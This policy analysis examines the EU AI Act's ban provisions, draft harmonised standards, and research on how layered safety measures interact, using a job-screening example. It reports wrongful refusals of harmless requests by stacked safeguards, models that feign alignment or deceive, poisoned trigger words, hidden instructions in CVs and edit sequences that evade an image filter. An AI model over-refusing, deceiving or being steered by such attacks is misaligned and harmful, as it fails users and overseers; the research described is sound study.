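Suppose a photo-editing app has a model that refuses plainly worded requests to undress someone and a filter that checks each finished image. Users discover that a series of innocent-looking edits gets past both, so the app produces banned images even though the refusal training and the filter may each have passed their own tests. An authority would have to judge whether the safeguards together reliably prevent such images, and under the recital, providers should consider foreseeable ways around them.

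Even on this view, results alone do not settle compliance, because the safeguards only have to be reasonable for the specific system. A single image that gets through therefore does not prove a breach. The law also sets no maximum failure rate, so an authority would have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be.

The ban in Article 5 lies outside conformity assessment, which covers only Articles 8 to 15. It applies to any AI system, including image generators that are not high-risk and never undergo an assessment. It does not require a declaration or a CE marking, and passing a conformity assessment would not make a prohibited system legal. The grace period for older high-risk systems does not exempt them from the ban. The maximum fine for violating it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other duties, according to *Artificial Intelligence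 Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

Legislators could not simply copy this wording to cover unfair rejections. An investigator can usually tell that the photo-editing app's safeguards failed by looking at the image and checking whether the person consented. But an unfair rejection looks the same as a fair one, so an investigator would have to compare many applications to show that the safeguards had failed.

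## Whether the harmonised standards call for a test of combined measures

The Act does not expressly require the job-screening company to test its filter and its recruiters together, but a technical standard could require this. European standards organisations are turning the high-risk requirements into detailed instructions, and many providers will probably follow these and do little more. Only the quality management standard is finished. The risk management standard, which matters most for combined measures, is still a draft.

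### What a provider gains from following a standard

The process starts with a request from the Commission. For AI, the Commission sent its first request to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025. It asked for standards in ten areas, which largely match the requirements for high-risk systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

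From then on, a system that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. If the risk management standard did not require a joint trial, and the job-screening company followed it exactly, an authority that suspected 35 unfair rejections instead of 20 would need its own evidence and might have to organise a joint trial itself. If the standard did require a joint trial, a company that skipped it could not rely on the presumption for that point and would have to justify its approach some other way.

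Standards are voluntary, but the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that their main users are private companies, which want the legal certainty that the presumption of conformity gives them. A company with a limited budget has little reason to pay for a trial that the standard leaves out, unless it worries about harm to applicants or about being sued.

The presumption extends only to what a standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches legal requirements to its clauses, so the risk management standard's annex matters to the dispute over Article 9(4), the paragraph on interaction. If the annex leaves that paragraph out, following the standard will create no presumption about interactions, and providers will still have to work out what "due consideration" means. If the annex matches the paragraph to a clause that providers can satisfy by reviewing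 documents, they will probably do that as normal practice.

### The standards so far

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists JTC 21's main projects as of July 2026, when the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more. Many of these, such as a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, have little to do with high-risk systems. The table shows the most relevant ones; "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

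| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026, submitted for comments |
| Data | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Draft of May 2026, submitted for comments |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
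| Accuracy and robustness | No general standard among the main projects; prEN 18281 covers the accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Some older descriptions of these projects are out of date because JTC 21 has since split prEN 18229-1, which covered logging, transparency and human oversight, into three documents. The data sheet lists no general standard on accuracy and robustness, but it covers only major projects, so someone may still be writing one. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating language systems, may eventually help with software that reads job applications, but it was also unfinished.

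The quality management standard is the only one in the table that the Commission has cited. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers how a provider organises its work under Article 17. A provider that follows it must still show that its software meets Articles 8 to 15, and no cited standard yet helps with that.

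The quality management standard took about a year to go from a draft for comments in October 2025 to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission could cite it around May 2027, about seven months before the requirements apply to job screening. This estimate is rough because the risk management standard may prove more controversial.

### What the quality management standard adds

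EN 18286 probably changes much less for combined measures than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests. That publication presents the standard as part of a broader suite and says that it "changes everything". Under the October 2025 draft, included in CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the provider selects an approach that provides compliance with "each applicable essential requirement". It may use cited standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions, alone or in combination. These are methods for showing compliance, and a company could combine them while going through the requirements separately, without considering how its measures affect one another.

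The definitions of verification and validation provide a better basis for a joint test. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets specified requirements. Validation also means confirming that those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. If the job-screening company requires its filter to remove 98% of references to pregnancy, it can verify this by running the filter on sample summaries. To validate the filter, it would also have to check whether that requirement helps recruiters choose fairly, and the maternity-leave case suggests it does not.

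However, verification can rely on an inspection, alternative calculations or a review of documents instead of a test. For risks to fundamental rights, a note suggests real-world testing of how well the risk controls work, consultation with people who might be affected, or a review by independent experts from several fields. These are all optional, so a joint trial with recruiters would fit the note, but so would a meeting with a few experts.

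An annex to the draft has a section headed "Harmonized standard interactions". The annex covers how the quality management standard relates to other standards, so the section is probably not about interactions between safety measures.

The published standard may differ from this draft. CEN's members could comment on the draft, and CEN's catalogue records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

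### The draft on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It does not set any acceptable levels, so an assessor could not look up the right number in the standard. The job-screening company could tolerate at most 25 unfair rejections per 100, while a competitor chose 40. Both would need to give reasons for their limits, and the draft has annexes on objective evidence and on criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

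The draft has one process for setting criteria for residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. It also has clauses on testing, verifying risk controls, checking that risk control is complete, and evaluating the overall residual risk. Any of these could include a duty to examine combined measures, but the free sample ends in the definitions, so readers have to buy the document to see what the clauses require.

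According to its table of contents, the clauses on verification, residual risk, completeness and overall residual risk together take up less than three pages, while the clause on acceptability criteria takes up about four. A detailed method for testing combinations would hardly fit into the first four clauses, but a duty to check whether measures interfere with each other needs only a sentence.

Some of the definitions support testing the software with its users. According to a note, performance "is evaluated in the context of use", which for this software means recruiters reading summaries. Under another note, the reasonably foreseeable misuse that providers must consider includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user. This might well cover a recruiter who relies on the summaries although the instructions say to open the original applications. The company would then have to consider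 what such a recruiter misses, and it could discover the filter's effect that way.

### A comparison with medical devices

The draft is based on established principles of risk management for product safety. The best-known example is probably ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. Its 2019 edition has a very similar sequence of steps to the draft, with two notable exceptions.

| ISO 14971 (2019) | Draft prEN 18228 (May 2026) |
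|---|---|
| Implementation of risk control measures, including verification (7.2) | Implementation and verification of risk control measures (9.2) |
| Residual risk evaluation (7.3) | Residual risk evaluation (9.3) |
| Benefit-risk analysis (7.4) | No separate heading |
| Risks arising from risk control measures (7.5) | No separate heading |
| Completeness of risk control (7.6) | Completeness of risk control (9.4) |
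| Evaluation of overall residual risk (8) | Evaluation of overall residual risk (10) |

Clause 7.5 of ISO 14971 comes closest to requiring manufacturers to look for interactions. The manufacturer must review whether its risk controls create new hazards or hazardous situations, and whether they affect the risks it has already estimated. For example, a filter added to an infusion line to catch air bubbles might clog and slow the flow of a drug. The manufacturer must then manage that new risk too.

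If the job-screening company had to follow the same rule, it would have good reason to notice the filter's effect on recruiters, and would then have to raise its estimate of how many unfair scores go uncorrected. But the rule requires a review, not necessarily a trial, so the company could still underestimate how many applicants the filter affects. The rule also covers only new or changed risks, so no one would have to check whether two measures help each other.

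prEN 18228 has no heading for testing combined measures, but it may still include the duty under residual risk evaluation or completeness of risk control. The word "completeness" is not enough to show that it does. In ISO 14971, the completeness clause requires the manufacturer to check that it has considered the risks from all identified hazardous situations and finished all its risk control activities. If clause 9.4 of prEN 18228 has the same meaning, it would help with the maternity-leave problem only if somebody had already identified that problem.

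### How a provider could evaluate the overall residual risk

ISO 14971 does not prescribe a formula for evaluating overall residual risk. The manufacturer must decide in advance, in its risk management plan, how it will evaluate this risk and what it will accept. After applying its risk controls, it considers all the remaining risks together and weighs them against the medical benefits of using the device. If the overall risk is not acceptable, the manufacturer can consider further controls or change the device or its intended use.

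A method of this kind can include or miss interactions between the measures. If prEN 18228 left the choice of method to the provider in the same way, the job-screening company could multiply its separate results and conclude that it meets its limit, or run a joint trial and conclude that it does not. Either approach would count as an evaluation of overall residual risk unless the standard specified what kind of evidence the company needs.

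If a provider estimates each residual risk with the other measures absent, adding up those risks will still miss any effects the measures have on each other. The standard could prevent this with a fairly short rule, for example one requiring providers to estimate residual risks with all measures operating as intended or explain why separate estimates are reliable. Providers would not have to run an expensive trial for every minor risk.

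### Whether the standards work together

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that the ten areas cannot be considered in isolation and that the standards should "explicitly capture the various interdependencies and trade-offs between requirements". It also says that providers should demonstrate through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk mitigation measures work. The brief does not mention a test that switches measures on and off, and it does not necessarily represent the Commission's official position.

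Its advice on human oversight is the most useful for the job-screening company. It recommends that standards define the criteria for testing how well oversight prevents or minimises risks, and that the tests involve people where necessary. How much these tests show about combined measures depends on whether the recruiters taking part read filtered summaries, as they would in the finished product. JTC 21 could therefore make the human oversight standard much more useful for assessing combinations just by requiring providers to keep the other measures switched on during these tests.

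For cybersecurity, the brief recommends setting security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially when measures that protect a single component cannot be expected to work perfectly. For the hidden instructions in CVs, such an objective could limit the share of manipulated applications that still move up the ranking. This would cover the filter and the model's safety training together, since either could stop the manipulation.

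The drafts initially fell short of the European Commission's expectations. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission listed "the interplay between harmonised standards" among the main problems. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission did not explain what was wrong with this interplay. The officials may have meant inconsistent terms or overlapping documents more than gaps in testing, so their finding is only indirect evidence about testing combined measures.

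The drafts of May 2026 refer to one another. A normative reference makes some or all of another document's content part of a standard's own requirements. The risk management draft has one such reference, to prEN 18229-1, which it still calls the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Since prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, JTC 21 will have to update the reference if it wants to keep the link between risk management and human oversight.

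The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in turn refers to the standards on risk management and quality management. How much a system must record depends on the hazardous situations the provider has identified. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and its cause. The draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, and notes that a set of events can help analyse causes or things that occur together.

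This could help the job-screening company compare the filter's deletions with the recruiters' corrections. But the definition alone does not require the company to log those events, and such logs build up only when people use the software, so before the first sale they would have to come from a trial.

### The planned report on the standards' architecture

JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report, TR 18347, called *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The title suggests a guide to how the standards fit together, which might explain, for example, how a provider should use risk management results when testing human oversight. In July 2026 the committee was still working on the report, and the draft was not open for public comment.

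Even a very good technical report would have limited legal force, because it gives information and does not set requirements. The Joint Research Centre notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. If the duty to examine combinations appeared only in TR 18347, a company could ignore it and still claim to follow the harmonised standards. An assessor might nevertheless treat the report as a sign of what specialists consider good practice.

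### Whether a joint test can meet the Commission's criteria

The Commission will review the finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be appropriate and reproducible, so that they can demonstrate compliance objectively. A trial with recruiters is harder to reproduce than a test of a filter, because two groups of recruiters will rarely give exactly the same result. A standard could reduce this problem by specifying how to choose the recruiters, how many to include and how much uncertainty in the result is acceptable.

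Another criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a business. This could make it hard for a standard to limit how many applications an employer gives each recruiter. A standard should still be able to require the provider to test the software at a realistic workload.

The checklist also makes it harder for JTC 21 to adopt a vague duty to "consider interactions", which would leave each provider to decide what to do. The committee could add a specific method, but specialists might find it hard to agree on one that suits job screening, medical scans and power grids. Or it could leave the choice to providers and risk an objection from the Commission. A detailed test might be easier to include in standards for particular sectors.

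### The dispute over how the standards are made

The public cannot easily find out whether anyone in JTC 21 has proposed a joint test, because CEN and CENELEC do not share working documents with outsiders and their code of conduct restricts what experts may reveal about other participants. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the Commission should require minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations to be published.

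The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The complainant argued that rules with this status need an open and accountable process, especially when they affect fundamental rights.

The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. It saw no overriding public interest in releasing minutes and preparatory documents, and said that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also defended the role of industry, saying that writing technical specifications takes expertise and that companies are their main users. According to a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, civil society, public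 authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee's members. However, the Commission has no official figures of its own, and the number of experts does not show how much influence each has.

Several participants have good reason to care how measures affect applicants. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Trade unions and consumer groups are represented on the committee, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, takes an active part. These groups could raise a problem like the maternity-leave case, but small companies might resist a test that is expensive to run.

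In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in April that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the standards work, but that important questions about transparency remained. She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her decision concerns the process, so it does not settle whether the standards will deal adequately with combined measures.

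Critics also face a faster procedure, because in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends this as an exceptional and temporary response to urgent demand. The group consists of experts who were already active, and the working groups can still comment on its drafts. National members and other stakeholders can comment during the public enquiry.

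The faster procedure could still delay a duty to test combinations. If the enquiry has a positive outcome and the organisations skip the formal vote, they will address the comments in the next version of the standard. If an equality body proposed a joint test during the enquiry, the first edition might therefore omit it even if most experts agreed with it. The quality management standard went through a formal vote, but it is not yet clear whether the risk management standard will.

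After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. If prEN 18228 claimed to cover Article 9(4) but did not require providers to consider interactions, an objector would have a fairly strong case. The Commission has also said it would reconsider writing common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. In the meantime, providers that followed the standard could rely on the presumption of conformity.

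## Whether technical safety measures change each other's effects

A standard that required joint tests would make conformity assessment more expensive, which would be hard to justify if safety measures rarely affected one another. Machine-learning researchers have studied these effects for years, first in models that classify images or rows in a table and more recently in language models. In their experiments, some measures weaken each other, some help each other and some have no effect on each other. The result often changes with the model, the data or how it is measured, so it is hard to predict for a new product.

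Most of these studies look at side effects, such as whether a measure that protects privacy also makes a model less fair. Fewer test two measures separately and then together, which is necessary to calculate an interaction. Side effects still matter for an assessment, because if one measure makes a model less fair, the provider's measures against bias have more bias to correct.

### Robustness, fairness and privacy

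Adversarial training is a common way to meet the robustness requirement in Article 15. The developer changes training examples slightly, in ways that would mislead the model, and trains it to give the right answer anyway.

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed what researchers then knew about the side effects of this and other measures. They proposed that the underlying causes are overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation, where the model's behaviour depends heavily on individual training records.

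Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered examples, usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. An ordinary model gets some of its accuracy from patterns that are useful but easy to disturb, and adversarial training forces it to rely on more stable ones. The model also memorises some of the altered examples, so its responses to records from the training data differ more from its responses to other records. An outsider can then more easily work out whose data the developer used. Fairness can also suffer, because robustness improves less for rare kinds of cases than for common ones.

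Privacy and fairness measures can also weaken each other. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. This makes people in the training data harder to identify, but it tends to reduce accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for others. Fairness methods can make people from minority groups easier to identify, because a model that treats groups more equally may have memorised some of their records.

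*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) examines which measures a developer can safely combine. It finds that measures can conflict when one relies on a weakness that another removes, or when a later measure undoes an earlier one's changes. For instance, some developers add marked examples to the training data so that they can later recognise a stolen copy of the model. This works because the model memorises these unusual examples, but adversarial training suppresses them.

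The researchers turned these causes into a short series of questions for predicting whether two measures would work together. They tested the predictions in experiments on 30 pairs of measures, using two sets of images, and found a balanced accuracy of 86%. A simpler rule, that measures work together if developers apply them at different stages, had a balanced accuracy of 36%.

However, the 30 pairs leave out ten in which both measures act during training. These include adversarial training with a fairness method, and either of them with differential privacy, which are probably the pairs that matter most for a system that ranks people. The method predicts a conflict for all ten. It also does not account for accuracy. When Duddu and colleagues tested measures individually, adversarial training raised accuracy on manipulated pictures of clothes from 8% to 77%, but lowered it on normal ones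 from 91% to 87%.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested one of the missing pairs on data closer to job screening. They trained models on 45,222 records of adults, with details such as age, education and working hours, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some models had ordinary training, some had adversarial training, and others had adversarial training with a limit on how far the average scores of men and women could differ.

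The table shows averages over three runs for a small neural network. Accuracy is the average of the network's accuracy on high earners and on low earners. The gap is the percentage of men predicted to be high earners minus the percentage of women predicted to be, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, normal inputs | Accuracy, manipulated inputs | Gap, normal inputs | Gap, manipulated inputs |
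|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial, with fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal inputs by less than one point and hardly changed the gap between men and women on those inputs. It helped fairness on manipulated inputs by keeping the gap from growing. Adding the fairness limit roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by about three more points.

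On a second measure of fairness, the fairness limit reversed the gap between men and women instead of closing it. Among actual high earners, the ordinary network correctly identified men more often than women, by 8.0 points. With adversarial training and the fairness limit, it identified women more often than men, by 8.7 points. The exact size is uncertain because the figures varied by about five points between runs. An assessor who looked only at the first measure would have seen only improvement. The study does not include a model with the fairness limit alone, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made the limit more or less effective.

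Measures can also help with risks they were not designed for. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) published software for testing such effects and tried it on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model they trained to classify short texts. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a trigger word that makes a model give a particular answer. When 67 of the 67,349 training records were tampered with, the trigger worked about 99% of the time on a model with ordinary training and 2% of the time on one with a strict form of differential privacy.

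With 3,367 tampered records, the trigger worked about 99% of the time on both. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, but not the combined influence of thousands of records that push the model in the same direction. The strict setting also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 points. Waheed and colleagues point out that testing at a single level of tampering would have made the measure look either better or worse than it is.

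In another of their experiments, on census data, adversarial training barely affected privacy. An outsider's accuracy in guessing a person's race or sex rose by about two points, and the researchers had decided to treat changes under five points as normal variation. Results on a set of face images were less consistent.

Overall accuracy can hide effects on small groups, so a job-screening company that reported only that figure could miss them. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, applied five fairness methods to variants of six datasets and measured how easily an outsider could tell whether a person's record was in the training data. Whether the fairness methods made this easier depended on the type of model, the size of the group and the method. Differential privacy reliably reduced the risk, but for some groups, often underrepresented ones,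 accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing.

Privacy can also conflict with robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) compares three general-purpose privacy measures and finds that the less a model leaked about its training data, the less robust it was to manipulated inputs.

### Whether a filter catches what safety training misses

For the job-screening company, the most relevant combination is the language model's safety training and a content filter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a simple test of this combination. The researchers gave a language model 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, first without a filter and then with Jev, a filter that scans each prompt before it reaches the model.

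The model answered 527 of the harmful prompts without the filter and 17 with it, so the filter caught about 97% of the harmful prompts that the model's own training had missed. It stopped 347 of 349 in one collection of prompts and 163 of 178 in the other. To calculate an interaction, one would also need to know how many the filter would have caught of the other 193 harmful prompts, which the model refused by itself.

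A second measure is much less useful if it fails in the same cases as the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all fail in the same conditions.

Dung and Mai then compare seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions in which they might fail. In one, a model only pretends to share its developers' aims during training. In another, it behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

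Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all easy to add to current models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two are vulnerable to the same five and one more. If a model's developer used both human and AI feedback, the job-screening company should not count them as two independent safeguards.

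Some techniques differ more in their weaknesses. Dung and Mai think that combining AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal states, could cover almost all the conditions. They do not know whether the two are compatible in practice.

This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It concerns catastrophic risks from very capable systems and leaves out monitoring, so it does not show whether a filter and safety training fail together. The text and the summary table also disagree in places. For example, Dung and Mai write that systems trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but their table marks both conditions as no problem for that technique.

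Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured shared failures directly in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and found that some harmful requests were hard for nearly every measure to stop. Combinations also often let through more harmful requests than tests of the separate measures had predicted. In a simulated control room described in *NRT-Bench* (2026), the same set of guardrails reduced failures with one language model and increased them with another.

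### Wrongful refusals from stacked measures

A safety measure can also block things it should let through. In job screening, the model might refuse to score a nurse whose CV mentions drug overdoses, or the filter might flag a security tester who describes breaking into networks. Each added measure is another chance for this to happen.

Adding the Jev filter raised wrongful refusals from 3 to 27 of the 250 safe prompts in the test. The model still refused three, and the filter blocked the other 24. One of the three refusals recorded without the filter was a counting error, because the model had given a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. The two measures' mistakes added up here with almost no interaction, but together they left more than one in ten safe prompts unanswered.

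Alotaibi and Ahmed found a more complicated pattern with seven measures on Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023. Two check the text for unusual wording, and one is a separate model that classifies harmful content. Two more examine the main model's internal states. The last two change how the main model responds. One adds instructions that encourage it to refuse, and the other gives it several slightly altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote. The researchers tested each measure alone and all seven together on the same 100 harmless requests.

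| Measures in use | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None, only the model | 8% |
| The most restrictive single measure | 39% |
| All seven, if the system refused only what at least one measure refused alone | 60% |
| All seven, if their refusals were independent | 81% |
| All seven, tested together | 83% |

The measures interact, but a provider that knew only the refusal rate of each measure and the joint result could miss this. Multiplying the individual rates gives a prediction of 81%, close to the joint result of 83%, because two opposite effects nearly cancel out. Many of the measures refuse the same requests, which keeps the total down, but the complete system also refused 23 requests that no measure had refused alone. The prediction of 81% is also too high, because each measure's rate includes the 8% of requests that the model refuses anyway. Counting those refusals only once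 gives a prediction of about 68%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the 23 extra refusals to the measures that change how the model responds. The added instructions and the altered copies together cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the measures that read the model's internal states then work with states that have already changed. The complete system did even worse on a separate set of harmless requests, refusing 398 of 400. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training, the system refused every harmless request.

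Other researchers have added measures without this side effect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a measure that changes a model's internal states only when a detector recognises a harmful request. Without the measure, one model wrongly refused 32% of harmless prompts and another refused 3%. Both figures stayed the same with the measure switched on, because the detector did not react to any of the 100 harmless prompts in either test and so the measure never changed the models' internal states.

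How a safety measure works seems to matter more than whether one is added. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports almost no wrongful refusals with its own method, while a rival method often increased them by ten percentage points or more. The model also matters. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports that the choice of added measure made little difference to wrongful refusals in Qwen3, which already has strong safety training.

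Adding safety measures can reduce wrongful refusals. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes adding checks, one stage at a time, to an AI research assistant running on OpenAI's o4-mini. A check on the user's request raised the share of harmful cases the system handled safely from 32% to 45% and cut wrongful refusals from 14% to 6%. With checks at every stage, the system handled 54% of harmful cases safely, and wrongful refusals were about 7%.

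A check that only blocks requests cannot turn a refusal into an answer, so this check must have changed how the system treated harmless requests. But the researchers added each later check to the earlier ones, so their results do not show what the later checks would do alone.

Developers can also train a model to suit its filter. A filter typically scores each output and blocks those above a limit, so it makes most of its mistakes near that limit. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for producing outputs the filter can classify with confidence. In one version, the filter's score was the only reward, and the larger models in the study still improved, as judged by a language model. A model trained this way might do less well with a different filter, so a provider that replaced the filter would have reason to test the model with the new one.

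### How later fine-tuning affects safety training

The job-screening company might fine-tune its licensed model on past applications so that it writes better summaries. Such fine-tuning can weaken the safety training the developer gave the model, even if the new data is harmless.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that overall safety fell significantly when researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary programming tasks, even though their methods changed or added only a small part of each model. The models also gave more biased answers to some questions about social groups. Methods that insert small extra components into the model usually did less damage than methods that train a kind of permanent prompt.

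The study also found that Google's Gemma became more biased as it became safer and more useful, while Mistral's model showed the opposite pattern. A company that switched from one to the other could not assume that a gain in safety would affect fairness in the same way.

Some kinds of fine-tuning do much broader damage. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in many unrelated areas. Dung and Mai expect all three of the cheap training techniques to be vulnerable to this, so using more than one of them would probably not prevent it. The job-screening company is unlikely to train its model on insecure code, but it might use past hiring decisions that contain discrimination. The experiment does not show whether that would have similarly broad effects.

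Developers can try to restore a model's safety after fine-tuning, but the result may depend on another safety measure. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three ways to do this in models trained to reason better. Every model had a safety guardrail in its context during the restoration, and the researchers later tested the models without it. The method that scored highest during training brought no improvement in that test.

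A provider that tested such a model only with the guardrail in place could easily credit the model with safety that came from the guardrail. The comparison between methods is rough, because the highest-scoring method used 1,000 training prompts and the others used 30. But the job-screening company would have the same problem if its licensed model depended on safety instructions that the company later shortened or replaced.

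Safety training can also make a model worse at its main task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this loss the safety tax and compares it to the accuracy that image classifiers lose through adversarial training. In studies it reviews, safety training reduced performance in reading comprehension, translation and problem solving. Job screening depends on reading comprehension, so safety training could make a screening model less accurate at judging whether an applicant meets a job's requirements.

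### From research models to job-screening software

None of these experiments used a complete recruitment product. The income data used by Rivas and Frank is the closest in subject to recruitment, but their models took a short row of facts about each person as input, while job-screening software processes whole CVs and generates summaries. Their attacks also changed numbers such as age and working hours, and adversarial training on altered numbers would not necessarily help against an applicant who hides instructions in white text.

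The models are also mostly small or old. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023, and current models are far more capable and may be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The result for Qwen3 suggests that added measures may matter less when a model already has strong safety training. But strong training alone does not guarantee this, since the system that refused everything was built on Llama 2, which had stronger safety training than Vicuna.

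Because the job-screening software has two technical measures, not seven, the test of the Jev filter is a better guide than the experiment with Vicuna. In that test, the filter and the model rarely refused the same safe prompts, and they hardly affected each other's wrongful refusals. If the same were true of job screening, the company could estimate total wrongful refusals fairly well by testing each measure separately, but it would have to check this on real applications. Many of the safe prompts in the Jev test contain words that sound dangerous, so they probably cause more refusals than an ordinary set of CVs would.

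A research test usually counts a refusal as a single event, but a hiring system can fail an applicant in less visible ways. The model might summarize an application but leave out a job because the job involved weapons or drugs, which would lower the applicant's score without producing an error message. A company that counted only outright refusals would miss these omissions, which could affect some professions or groups more than others.

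The mechanisms found in these experiments generalize better than the measured effects. In most of the experiments, measures affected each other when one changed the model or the material that another worked with. The added instructions on Vicuna changed the internal states that other measures read, and fine-tuning changed the model that safety training had shaped. The detector that never reacted to harmless prompts changed nothing about them, so wrongful refusals stayed the same.

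The job-screening company could use this to decide which combinations to test first. If its scan for hidden instructions only sends suspicious files to a recruiter, the model reads all the other applications unchanged, so the scan should not affect its output for them. If the scan deletes suspicious passages and passes on the rest, the model scores a different document, so the company would need to test the scan and the model together. It would have reason to repeat that test after fine-tuning the model, because fine-tuning can change both what the model refuses and what it writes in the summaries.

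## Whether human oversight makes up for what the technical measures miss

Any error that gets past the model's safety training and the filter reaches the recruiter, the last person who can stop an unfair rejection. Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at these remaining risks. In experiments on hiring, medicine and programming, reviewers caught some errors and missed many. Technical measures can also make the remaining errors harder to notice.

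### What the provider and the employer each have to do

Article 14 governs how the provider delivers the system but sets no standard for how many errors reviewers must catch. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must give reviewers the abilities listed in the article, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". For automation bias, the article requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the output.

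Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough to meet the duty on automation bias, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not achieve this. They see a considerable risk that providers will think a warning is enough.

Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think employers should have to counter it where they control its causes. Employers control many of them, including workload, training, tiredness and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. The explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions.

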